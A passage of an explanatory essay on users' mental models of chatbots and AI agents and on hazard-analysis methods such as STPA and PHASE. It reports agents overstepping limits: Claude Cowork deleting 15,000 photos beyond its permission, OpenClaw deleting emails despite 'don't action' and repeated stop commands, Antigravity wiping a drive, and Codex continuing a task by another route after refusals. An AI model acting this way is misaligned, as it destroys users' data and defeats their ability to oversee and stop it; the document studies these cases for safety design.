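This check is easy and likely to catch the error. Searching for nine case names takes perhaps a quarter of an hour and requires no legal training, whereas a patient who wants to check a diagnosis may need a scan and a doctor. A rule of never citing a judgment without opening it would have protected Harber whatever she believed about AI. However, a chatbot may also cite a real judgment and misstate what the court decided, and spotting that requires reading and understanding the judgment.

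Invented cases harm other people too. The tribunal pointed out that they waste its time and public money, leaving less of both for people waiting for a hearing. The law on reasonable excuses was well settled, so the nine cases were unlikely to change the result of Harber's appeal. In a less settled area of law, an invented precedent that nobody checked could do more damage.

### What users gain

Chatbots also give people help they would otherwise go without. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches can make people anxious by showing severe or unlikely conditions first, and that the results are often fragmented and hard to judge. A chatbot can combine the information into one explanation, tailor it to the details a person gives and answer follow-up questions. In the research the paper reviews, users valued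 these features and felt they understood their symptoms better.

There is some evidence that AI tools can improve decisions as well as understanding. On the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients who used an AI platform for assessing symptoms became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Unusually, the study looked at the care people received as well as what they intended to do. Experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice and seek care have relied largely on stated intentions, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. Cotte and colleagues' results may not carry over to general chatbots, because the platform they studied was made for assessing symptoms.

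Many users are also more cautious than stories like the one from Jiangsu suggest. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 30 of the 63 had followed a chatbot's advice, and only 12 had checked what it told them against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. People who ignore the advice have less reason to check it, but at least 18 of the 63 must have followed it without checking.

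How much a user can gain from an AI tool depends on what they would do without it. Bean's control group had a good public health website and did as well as the chatbot users at choosing care, so a chatbot would have helped them little. The participants in the skin study had little success searching the web, and the AI nearly tripled their accuracy at naming the condition. The same is probably true of legal help. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may learn from a chatbot that a letter from the court requires a reply within 14 days, and can check the letter to confirm this. If the tenant would otherwise have left the letter unanswered, even a fallible explanation could keep them from losing their home.

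## People who let AI agents act for them

A tenant who asks a chatbot about a court letter still has to write and send the reply. An AI agent could write the reply and send it from the tenant's email account before the tenant has read it. With an agent, the user mainly decides what access to give it, which actions to approve and when to stop it.

### How an agent acts on an account

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are operations offered by other software, such as searching an inbox, sending a message or deleting a file. The program that runs the agent gives the model the user's request and a list of tools with descriptions. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to use, such as a recipient and a message. The program carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This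 repeats until the model produces a final reply, so a single request to arrange a trip can trigger dozens of operations.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to other services. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, explains why people without a software background find this hard to follow. An agent can discover new tools while it is working, and a tool's technical name may not reveal that it spends money or publishes something. No central authority checks that the tools' descriptions are complete.

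The same arrangement also allows a safeguard, a permission system between the model and the tools that can block an operation or hold it until the user approves. Unlike an instruction in the chat, which works only if the model follows it, a block works whatever text the model produces.

### What a user needs to know before delegating

To delegate safely, a user needs accurate beliefs about four things.

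| What the user needs to know | A mistaken belief | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | It can touch only the files I mentioned | It deletes something else in the same folder |
| Whether a limit is enforced or only read | If I write "ask me first", it cannot act until I answer | The model loses or misreads the sentence, and the agent acts |
| Whether an action can be undone | Deleted files go to the bin | The files are gone unless there is a copy elsewhere |
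| Whether a stop command works in time | It will stop when I tell it to | It finishes the job before the command takes effect |

Users may find it hardest to tell an enforced limit from one that the agent only reads, because both can appear in the setup for the same task. Anthropic has a guide to organising a desktop with Claude Cowork, its agent for working with files on a user's computer. Users following the guide grant access to the desktop or a folder when prompted. The guide lists rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional "context", which suggests that the model takes them into account but that nothing else enforces them. Someone who has just set up both could easily think that the deletion rules are as firm as the folder permission.

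Enforced limits can fail too. Yan built a permission system that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, and then applies the user's rule for each category. In simulations of a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. Yan chose to include ambiguous tools, so everyday error rates may be lower, but concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

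### Fifteen years of photographs

In February 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary office files. It deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs she had taken over 15 years, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent had used a typed command that bypasses the computer's Trash, and neither Apple's backup program nor ordinary recovery software helped. Davidov got the photographs back after Apple's support staff told him that iCloud, Apple's online storage service, keeps deleted files for 30 days.

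Davidov gave the agent permission to delete temporary files, but it was able to delete others too. If he thought naming the temporary files would protect everything else, he was wrong about what the agent could reach. He may also have expected to find anything it deleted in the Trash. He didn't publish a full account of what he believed, but he later advised people not to let the agent touch "anything that is hard to repair", which suggests he hadn't thought enough about whether its actions could be undone.

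The agent also had a wrong process model. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes its explanation that its script had run the delete command on what should have been a separate, empty folder. As in the Tupolev accident, two controllers in one system had false models at once. However, the model generated this explanation, so it is weaker evidence than a log of the commands would be. The rest of the story comes from Davidov's posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records it as an allegation. Landymore describes Davidov as a developer, so he was not a complete novice.

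William Baude, the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted, also recovered his files from an online storage service. In 2025, a Greek photographer and graphic designer reported that Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with agents, had wiped an entire drive on his computer. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover the files, according to a report by The Register that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In all three cases, recovery depended on whether a copy existed elsewhere.

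### An inbox and a stop command

The best-documented case of an agent that did not stop involves Summer Yue, who knows far more about AI than most users. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*), so her job is to make AI systems behave as people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose website, according to Fortune (2026), opens with the promise that it "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights".

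Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting them anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of her messages. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and she had to run to its host computer.

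Yue said the inbox was too large. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process at once, the program replaces the earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Her instruction was lost during compaction. She had treated it as a condition the agent had to meet before acting, but it was only a sentence in the conversation, so the summary could omit it.

She had first tested the arrangement on a small "toy" inbox. In a later post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said that weeks of success there had made her overconfident. The toy inbox had not triggered compaction, so she could not have learned from it what compaction would do to her instruction. Everyday driving was a similarly poor test of the car in the San Antonio crash.

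She was also wrong about how to stop it. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, the program would have acted on that word directly, while her longer, more urgent messages reached the agent as ordinary conversation. A person in her position has no reason to guess that adding words to "stop" makes it less effective. Even a working command would have come too late for the emails already deleted by 6:03.

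### Letting users write the rules

One possible remedy is to let users set enforced limits in advance, in terms they understand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. It sorted out an inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the trip plans in the evening.

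The user's request required 11 of the actions. Yan calls the other seven overreach because they went beyond the request. In these, the assistant proposed to call the airport to confirm the flight, add travel insurance for $12, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, post publicly that the user was travelling, buy a $25 lounge pass and read private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, but no label showing whether the request covered it.

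There were three permission designs, and each participant used one of them:

- Under per-action approval, the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Under automated review, a language model had already approved eight of the actions, and the participant decided on the rest, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Under standing rules, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. An "ask" rule produced a prompt each time an action in that category came up. Five actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

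| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. That difference amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person over the day under the standing rules. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

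The rules themselves allowed little overreach. Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions under this design. Users had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If these participants had answered their prompts as the per-action group did, the same rules would have blocked about 61 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did.

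### Why participants approved

Yan recorded participants' decisions and their ratings of the experience, but did not ask why they approved each action. The results fit some explanations for the approvals better than others.

Participants probably understood the actions themselves. A prompt to read the user's private messages described that action, and the page for writing rules explained that "ask" would pause the assistant for a decision. They might still have believed that an assistant working under their own rules would only propose things that fitted the request, and so treated prompts as a formality, but the study did not measure what they believed about the prompts. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so the feeling was a poor guide to how well a design protected them.

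Some participants probably approved actions because they wanted the help. Yan defines overreach by what the user asked for, and people often welcome help they did not ask for. Under the standing rules, all 31 participants who were asked about calling the airport approved the call. Approvals for reading private messages are harder to explain this way. Under the standing rules, 17 of 23 participants approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the per-action group.

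Before the simulated day began, participants said whether they would want an assistant to take similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action because their rule was "ask", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or clicked without thinking about their earlier answer. Differences in these preferences don't explain the gap between the designs. After accounting for them, approval was still 19.5 points higher under the standing rules than under automated review, almost the same as before.

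Fatigue does not explain the results well. If it were the main cause, the group with the most prompts should have approved the most overreach, but the per-action group had the most, at 18, and approved the least. Participants with standing rules did not rush compared with that group, since they spent about 9 seconds on each prompt and the per-action group spent about 8. Participants under automated review spent about 12. However, the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so the results can't show what happens after months of prompts.

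Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information weren't prompted about private messages. They would probably have refused, so leaving them out raised the approval rate. It doesn't affect the share of all overreach that went ahead, which was 60 per cent under the standing rules and 40 per cent under per-action approval.

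Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules participants later, without random assignment. Among people recruited before that point, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was wider, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them had used standing rules. The assistant was also simulated, so a lounge pass cost participants nothing, and people may be stricter with their own money.

The study shows that "ask" is less cautious than it looks. It sits between "allow" and "never" on the screen, but it postpones the decision, and when participants were later prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach and none of the required actions. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and in other categories "never" blocked 11 required actions. Yan suggests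 showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce before they choose it and, for reversible actions, adding a short countdown during which they can cancel.

### Approval fatigue and what software practitioners can see

People who build software for a living might be expected to have better mental models of agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 more. These practitioners mostly use agents to change code and run commands on their computers.

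In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved. The interviewees had to describe their understanding in their own words, and almost half said it was partial or that they had none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Practitioners learned what an agent had done mainly by looking at the results. Of those surveyed, 74 per cent reviewed its changes by hand, and 67 per cent checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. They were much less sure how it chose its actions, when it would ask for permission and what happened to their data. Some 63 per cent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

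Like other users, practitioners therefore rely on what they can see an agent do, but they can usually see more. Programmers have software that lists every changed line and can restore an earlier version. One interviewee relied on such software and on backups so that an agent's mistakes could be undone. Someone whose agent tidies a mailbox may have only the agent's own summary of what it did.

Approval fatigue, in which people stop examining permission requests because they receive so many, appears more clearly here than in Yan's short experiment. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after noticing that the requests were all similar, "I stopped caring". These volunteers were reporting on themselves and may have understated how careless they had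 become. Time pressure had a similar effect. One practitioner who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the agent's work.

Salerno and colleagues also report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. That rate could reflect severe fatigue, but it could also be reasonable if most of the requests are. In Yan's per-action group, participants approved 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the overreach. If only one prompt in 50 had been overreach, the same people would have approved 93 per cent of all prompts with no more fatigue. To detect fatigue, a researcher would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, and whether that rate rises as the prompts accumulate.

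Salerno and colleagues warn developers whose tools learn from users' past decisions not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from habit or haste. Yan proposes that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same person, and suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm. That would help only if users gave the suggestion more thought than they gave the earlier approvals.

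Practitioners' stated views on sharing private information were stricter than those of Yan's participants. In the survey, 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, whereas 10 of Yan's 35 participants chose "never" for private information. The questions were different, however, and Yan's results show that people who say "never" may still approve a particular request. Practitioners were also least worried about read access in general, and 98 per cent were more willing to grant it than other permissions. That makes sense for a file of program code, but an agent that can only read a mailbox or bank account can still expose private information, and restoring a backup can't undo that.

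Even experienced users can misjudge what a refusal covers. One interviewee was using Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others.

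Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for alternatives when a user denies them access to something, which is often useful, for instance when a task turns out not to need the sensitive file. But someone who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may mean that it must not obtain the passwords at all. If the permission system blocks only that file, the agent may still find one of them in an old email.

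## How hazard analysis records the mismatch

A user who refuses an agent access to a password file may believe that the refusal also covers passwords stored elsewhere. Hazard analysis is the engineering work of finding such problems before release, when a company can still change the permission system. Many methods have no obvious place to record what a user believes. STPA does, though this step comes later in the analysis than a newcomer might expect.

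### The four steps of STPA

The San Antonio crash is a convenient example because investigators recorded so much about it, but analysts normally do a hazard analysis before any crash.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths and injuries, and which hazards could lead to them. One hazard might be that the car does not keep a safe distance from other vehicles. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system and warn against entries such as "operator is distracted". Distraction is only one possible cause, and analysts who name a cause this early may overlook others.

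In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The driver goes at the top, the cruise control below him, and the brakes and engine at the bottom. Downward arrows stand for commands and upward arrows for feedback. For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analysts work out what the controller has to know and what feedback could supply that information. For example, if the driver must brake whenever the cruise control won't, he has to know when it won't. If no arrow carries that information, the analysts have found a likely mismatch before considering any particular accident.

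In the third step, the analysts list unsafe control actions. Each entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, its context and the hazard it leads to. One entry would be "The driver does not brake when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at more than 65 mph", with a reference to the hazard about safe distance. The analysts would keep this entry even though the car has automatic emergency braking, because in STPA they consider the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work. For the same reason, an analysis of an AI agent would include "The user authorises the deletion of the only copy" even if the agent shows a confirmation prompt first. Participants in Yan's study approved many of the unrequested actions that appeared in such prompts.

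The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. They also cover safe commands that have no effect, as when Summer Yue rightly told OpenClaw to stop but it kept deleting her emails. Leveson and Thomas point out that controllers commonly assume an earlier command has worked, especially when they get no feedback. Yue had assumed that her instruction to wait for her approval had worked.

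### The true context and the false belief

Beginners often write the false belief into the unsafe control action. For San Antonio, they would write "The driver does not brake when he wrongly believes that the car will". This breaks the handbook's rule that the context must describe the actual conditions.

The rule matters because analysts turn each entry into a requirement by reversing it. The correct entry becomes "The driver must brake when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at more than 65 mph". A designer can help the driver do that, for instance by adding a warning sound. The faulty entry becomes "The driver must brake when he wrongly believes that the car will". Nobody can follow this requirement, because people who hold a false belief don't know that it is false.

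The correct entry also remains valid if the analysts guessed wrong about what the user believed. In San Antonio, the car needed to brake whether the driver misunderstood it or was only looking at the map.

STPA therefore records a mismatch in two places. The third step gives the true state of affairs, and the fourth gives the controller's belief and explains how it arose. Thomas (2024) uses this approach in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* to describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft. The table shows it beside two possible scenarios involving people.

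| Unsafe control action in its true context | Belief that could cause it | How the belief could arise |
|---|---|---|
| The lander's computer shuts off the descent engines while the lander is in the air | The lander is on the ground | The legs vibrated as they unfolded, which set off the touchdown signal |
| A driver does not brake as the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 75 mph | The car will brake by itself | It has braked for slower cars hundreds of times |
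| A traveller does not check the entry rules for a trip that requires an ESTA | The trip requires no paperwork | A chatbot correctly said that the trip required no visa |

The lander fell and hit the surface at about 50 mph. Its sensors had worked within specification, and its software had done what the engineers specified.

### Four causes of a flawed process model

A scenario that says only "the user trusts the chatbot too much" is unfinished, because it doesn't explain why. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller's process model may not match reality:

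- The controller receives wrong feedback, as Mark Pollard did when ChatGPT misinformed him about his visa.
- The controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it. A nurse might silence a genuine alarm because the last ten were false.
- The feedback arrives late or not at all. The online seller may learn of an error in a customs form months after she posted the parcel.
- The necessary feedback does not exist. Someone reading a chatbot's answer, for example, normally can't see the model's own confidence in it.

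Each cause suggests a different remedy. A more accurate chatbot would have helped Pollard but would not help the nurse, who needs fewer false alarms. The seller needs to hear about errors sooner, and the company needs to add something to the screen for the chatbot's reader.

The analysts then have to explain what caused the feedback problem. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the autobrake does not brake because it has received no signal that the aircraft has landed. The scenario is incomplete until the analysts say why the signal is missing, for example because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and not turning fast enough. For a chatbot, they might find that the developer trained it to give short answers, which leave out documents the user did not ask about.

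It isn't always obvious which of the four causes applies. Mery Caldass received a true answer about visas, so an analyst could say she misread correct feedback. Thomas's newer version of the fourth step sorts scenarios by whether the controller's information correctly showed the true context. By that test, the chatbot's reply was inadequate feedback, because it did not show that she needed an ESTA. The classification affects whether a company changes the chatbot's answers or advises its customers to read them more carefully. Thomas reports that the new version often catches previously unknown flaws, but it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

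### France's three questions

The handbook explains how feedback goes wrong in more detail than why people act as they do. France (2017) set out to fill this gap in her MIT master's thesis with Engineering for Humans, the extension that she and Thomas also applied to Air France Flight 447. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) summarises it as three questions about the person in control.

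Analysts ask how the person chose the action. They consider the person's goals, the alternatives available, and pressures such as fatigue or lack of time. They also ask whether the person acted from habit, applied a rule or reasoned from a mental model. For example, someone may click "allow" on an agent's request because they always click it, because they approve anything that costs less than $20, or because they have thought about what the agent will do next. Correcting their mental model of the agent would help most if they had reasoned from it, and might change nothing if they clicked out of habit.

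An analyst using France's method also asks what the person believed about the system's state, its behaviour and its environment. Yue believed that her instruction to wait was still in force (state), that the agent would stop when she told it to (behaviour), and that a full inbox would be much like the small one she had practised on (environment). An analyst who considered only the stop command would find her belief about behaviour and probably miss the other two.

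Finally, analysts examine how the person came to hold these beliefs by looking at which information stands out, what the person expects to monitor and how much effort it takes to find out more. Yue's beliefs came partly from weeks of success. A warning in a manual would have had to outweigh that experience, whereas a message saying that the agent had just summarised the conversation would have reached her when she needed it.

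France applied the method to four versions of an automated parking system, each with a different level of automation, and showed that it could compare how the designs would affect the driver's behaviour. A company can therefore use it to choose between designs as well as to find faults in a finished one.

Phillips and colleagues used France's questions at a busy port in the Netherlands. When a container terminal there closes, signs direct approaching lorries to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and block the road outside the terminal. The researchers identified 92 unsafe control actions by everyone involved, from drivers to traffic controllers, and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them. A driver might head for a closed terminal because he has not noticed the signs, believes the terminal is about to reopen, or remembers when drivers could queue outside. Other drivers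 might also have told him that those who ignore the signs get in first. If that is true, telling him more about the port would not change his mind, and the port would have to make sure that drivers in the holding area got in first.

### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE by applying STPA to three AI systems in which the user has a different role. The first is the Dutch early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, where the doctor makes the final decision. The second is an algorithm that would set each insulin dose for people with diabetes without approval from the patient or anyone else. In the third, artists direct image generators to make storyboards, the sketches that plan a film.

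PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but broadens what analysts consider in them. Losses include harms that traditional safety engineering seldom covers, such as loss of privacy or creativity. Analysts examine how people develop and use the system, as well as the AI model itself. For each case study, the researchers drew separate diagrams for three parts of this process, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it in a clinic. The storyboarding analysis took 10 to 12 hours for each part, but gathering the information took much longer.

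PHASE also allows the same tool to have different roles. If doctors may ignore a sepsis alert, the alert is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is a command, and the tool sits above the doctor in the diagram. A doctor whose mental model includes the tool's frequent false alarms can allow for them when she is free to ignore an alert, but under the hospital's requirement she may have to act on an alert she doubts, so her knowledge may help the patient less.

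According to Rismani and colleagues, incorrect mental models are a common cause of loss scenarios and are characteristic of AI tools for non-expert users. Their guideline illustrates this with COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge might enter incorrect information about a defendant because he misunderstands what data the software needs. In a second scenario, the software gives him a score without any feedback on the quality of what he entered. Although the judge is an expert in law, he may never discover his mistake without that feedback.

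The guideline suggests finding two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action but gives little guidance on how to find out what users believe, so France's questions would be a useful addition. PHASE also separates causes from hazards less strictly than the handbook does. For the sepsis alert, it lists the physician's misunderstanding of the output as a hazard, which the handbook would treat as a cause. This matters little in the sepsis study because the list also includes a late diagnosis. But an analyst who listed only the misunderstanding would miss cases where a physician reads the alert correctly but is too busy to act on it.

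### A sepsis alert that passes its audit

An audit of an AI model usually measures how often it is right, and perhaps whether it is equally accurate for different groups of patients. Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis model could pass such an audit and still contribute to a baby's death, because the audit leaves out the doctor.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 premature babies develop sepsis. The tool raises an alert for 80 of them and misses 20. It also raises a false alarm for 90 of the other 900. An auditor would report that it catches 80 per cent of cases and correctly stays silent for 90 per cent of babies without sepsis, and the hospital might find both figures acceptable. (The figures are invented.)

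Suppose that 12 of the 20 babies the tool misses show symptoms that would normally lead a doctor to order a blood test in time. A doctor who uses the tool only as an extra warning will still test those 12. A doctor who assumes a baby is safe when there is no alert may wait and diagnose them late. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because a doctor who treats every alert as a diagnosis will give antibiotics to 90 babies who don't have sepsis. The audit result is the same for all three doctors, even though their patients are treated differently.

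In an STPA, the entry for the doctor who waits would be "The doctor does not order a blood test when a baby is developing sepsis". The loss scenario would add that there was no alert and that she believed the risk was low. Rismani and colleagues' analysis suggests that the tool might fail to raise an alert, or that she might have stopped paying attention after too many false ones. A blood test may not correct her belief quickly, because it detects the infection only once the disease is well advanced.

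The hospital could show doctors how many cases the tool misses. It could also require a blood test for any baby with certain symptoms, whatever the tool shows. The second measure would protect the 12 babies even if the doctor still misunderstood the tool, as long as she followed the rule.

These scenarios are predictions, because when Rismani and colleagues did their analysis, the tool was running in the background for research and clinicians were not using it for diagnosis. The analysts relied on published work and conversations with two people who had helped build the tool. Clinicians may misunderstand it in ways that neither the builders nor the analysts expected.

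### When capabilities outgrow safeguards

PHASE adds a type of loss scenario in which an AI system changes faster than the safeguards around it. The developer might retrain or update the model, or people might start using it for something new. Rismani and colleagues call this type unique to AI and say traditional STPA, which engineers apply to systems with fixed capabilities, does not typically cover it.

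Suppose an office worker uses an AI tool to draft emails and often leaves "[check price]" in a draft because she rereads each one before sending it. An update then allows the tool to send emails by itself when a draft looks finished. Her belief that no email is sent without her was correct until the update, but now a customer may receive one with a missing price. If the company's safety team analysed only the old version, its list of the tool's control actions will not include sending.

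Calling this problem unique to AI is probably too strong. At Shell Moerdijk, the plant's catalyst also changed while the operators' beliefs about it stayed the same, and the handbook tells analysts to consider changes over time. But unlike a change of catalyst, an update to an AI tool can add a new control action, such as sending emails, so the company may need to go back to the second step and redraw its diagram.

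### Other methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older and simpler than STPA. Analysts list each part of a system, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. In a common version, they score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. For the sepsis alert, they might consider what happens if the tool stops receiving a baby's heart rate. FMEA is good for finding parts that can break, but it is less suited to cases where a doctor misreads the alert's silence, because no part has broken. According to Water Online (2022), an FMEA may list "human error" as a cause, whereas STPA with France's extension also examines the mental models and conditions behind the error.

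Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and more, at a lower cost. Their summary deserves some caution because they developed STPA, but the Mars Polar Lander shows what a focus on broken parts can miss. According to Thomas, the lander's safety assessment relied on failure-based methods and overlooked a missing requirement that the software must not shut off the engines without a current touchdown signal.

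In use-related risk analysis, medical device manufacturers list each task a user performs, the mistakes the user could make and the harm that could follow. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to test the tasks that could cause serious harm with at least 15 people from each group of users. Testers watch for mistakes and then ask participants why they made them, so the manufacturer learns about users' false beliefs. But a small test can miss a less common misunderstanding. If 5 per cent of users misread an alert, the chance that a group of 15 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. The method also requires a full list of tasks, which would be very hard to write for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

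The two approaches can be combined. In an FDA-funded study, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2024) applied STPA to medical testing outside the central laboratory, including tests that people buy and use at home without training.

ISO 21448 is a standard for car hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It covers shortcomings in the car's intended design and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. In San Antonio, the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, which would be a shortcoming of the design. The driver's long looks at the map would be foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer would have to account for them too. This approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has few clearly unintended uses. Someone who asks one about chest pain is using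 it as its designers allow, but may still misunderstand the answer.

| Method | Where analysts start | How a user's false belief might appear |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The parts of the system and how each can fail | As "human error", or not at all |
| Use-related risk analysis | The user's tasks | As the reason for a mistake, often found in a test |
| Foreseeable misuse | Predictable use that the manufacturer did not intend | As a reason for the misuse |
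| STPA with France's questions | The losses to prevent | As a cause of an unsafe control action, with an account of how the belief arose |

### Comparing the two models by computer

With any of these methods, someone has to think of the right scenario. But if the system and the user's beliefs are both simple enough to write down exactly, a computer can search for mismatches between them. The computer scientist John Rushby demonstrated this in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002).

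Rushby described part of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot as a set of states, with rules for moving between them. He described a pilot's mental model the same way, but in less detail. A program called a model checker then searched the possible sequences of events for any that made the two descriptions disagree. The search can cover every case because there are finitely many combinations. If a system has 40 states and the mental model has 5, there are at most 200 pairs to examine.

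The model checker found a problem that researchers had already seen in a flight simulator. A crew set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. After the autopilot started to level off, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the level-off. The pilots still expected the aircraft to stop climbing, but it went past 5,000 feet.

This is much harder with a language model. A chatbot does not have a short list of states, and nobody can write down rules that exactly predict its responses. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages. Even if a computer could examine each one once, it would miss some responses, because the same message can get different replies.

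The user's mental model is also hard to specify. Rushby suggested that analysts could take a pilot's mental model from training materials, but most chatbot users have had no training. Their expectations may be no more definite than "it's usually right about recipes", which a model checker could not compare with anything.

The method could still help with the ordinary software around an AI agent. A permission system has a limited number of settings, such as whether the agent must ask before deleting a file, so analysts could describe them exactly and compare them with a user's simple belief, such as "once I turn on approval, it stays on until I turn it off". If restarting the program turned approval off, the model checker would find the mismatch, but it could not predict which file the agent would then try to delete.

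### Objections and replies

Analysts often have to guess what users believe. Phillips and colleagues based their study of lorry drivers on port documents and three interviews with two representatives of the port's management, and planned to interview drivers later. The people who run a system may know its users' complaints well and still be wrong about their reasons. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. That would catch some omissions, but a group of engineers could share the same wrong idea about patients. Interviews and tests with users are a better check. In the meantime, a wrong guess does limited damage because the unsafe control action describes the true context and stays on the list.

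Analysts may also lack training in psychology. Harrington's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) offers them a process for finding realistic scenarios involving people, and demonstrates it on over-the-counter tests.

STPA can record differences between users even when its diagram has only one box labelled "user", because the same unsafe control action can have several loss scenarios. One scenario might involve a customer who thinks a chatbot searches official records, and another a customer who thinks it makes everything up. The list of scenarios may become long, but the number of remedies need not grow as fast. Phillips and colleagues designed 29 measures that together addressed all of their 400-odd scenarios. Where users differ greatly, a measure that doesn't depend on their beliefs, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days, may protect more of them than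 an explanation written for one group.

STPA also does not estimate how often each scenario will happen. This is a problem for a company that has 400 scenarios and a small budget and needs to know which ones matter most. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense for parts that fail at random, and that software and people do not behave this way. A presentation on STPA from AVIATE (2024), an aviation project at the University of Illinois, adds that traditional calculations assume failures are independent. Even calculations for physical parts can be badly wrong. The handbook describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

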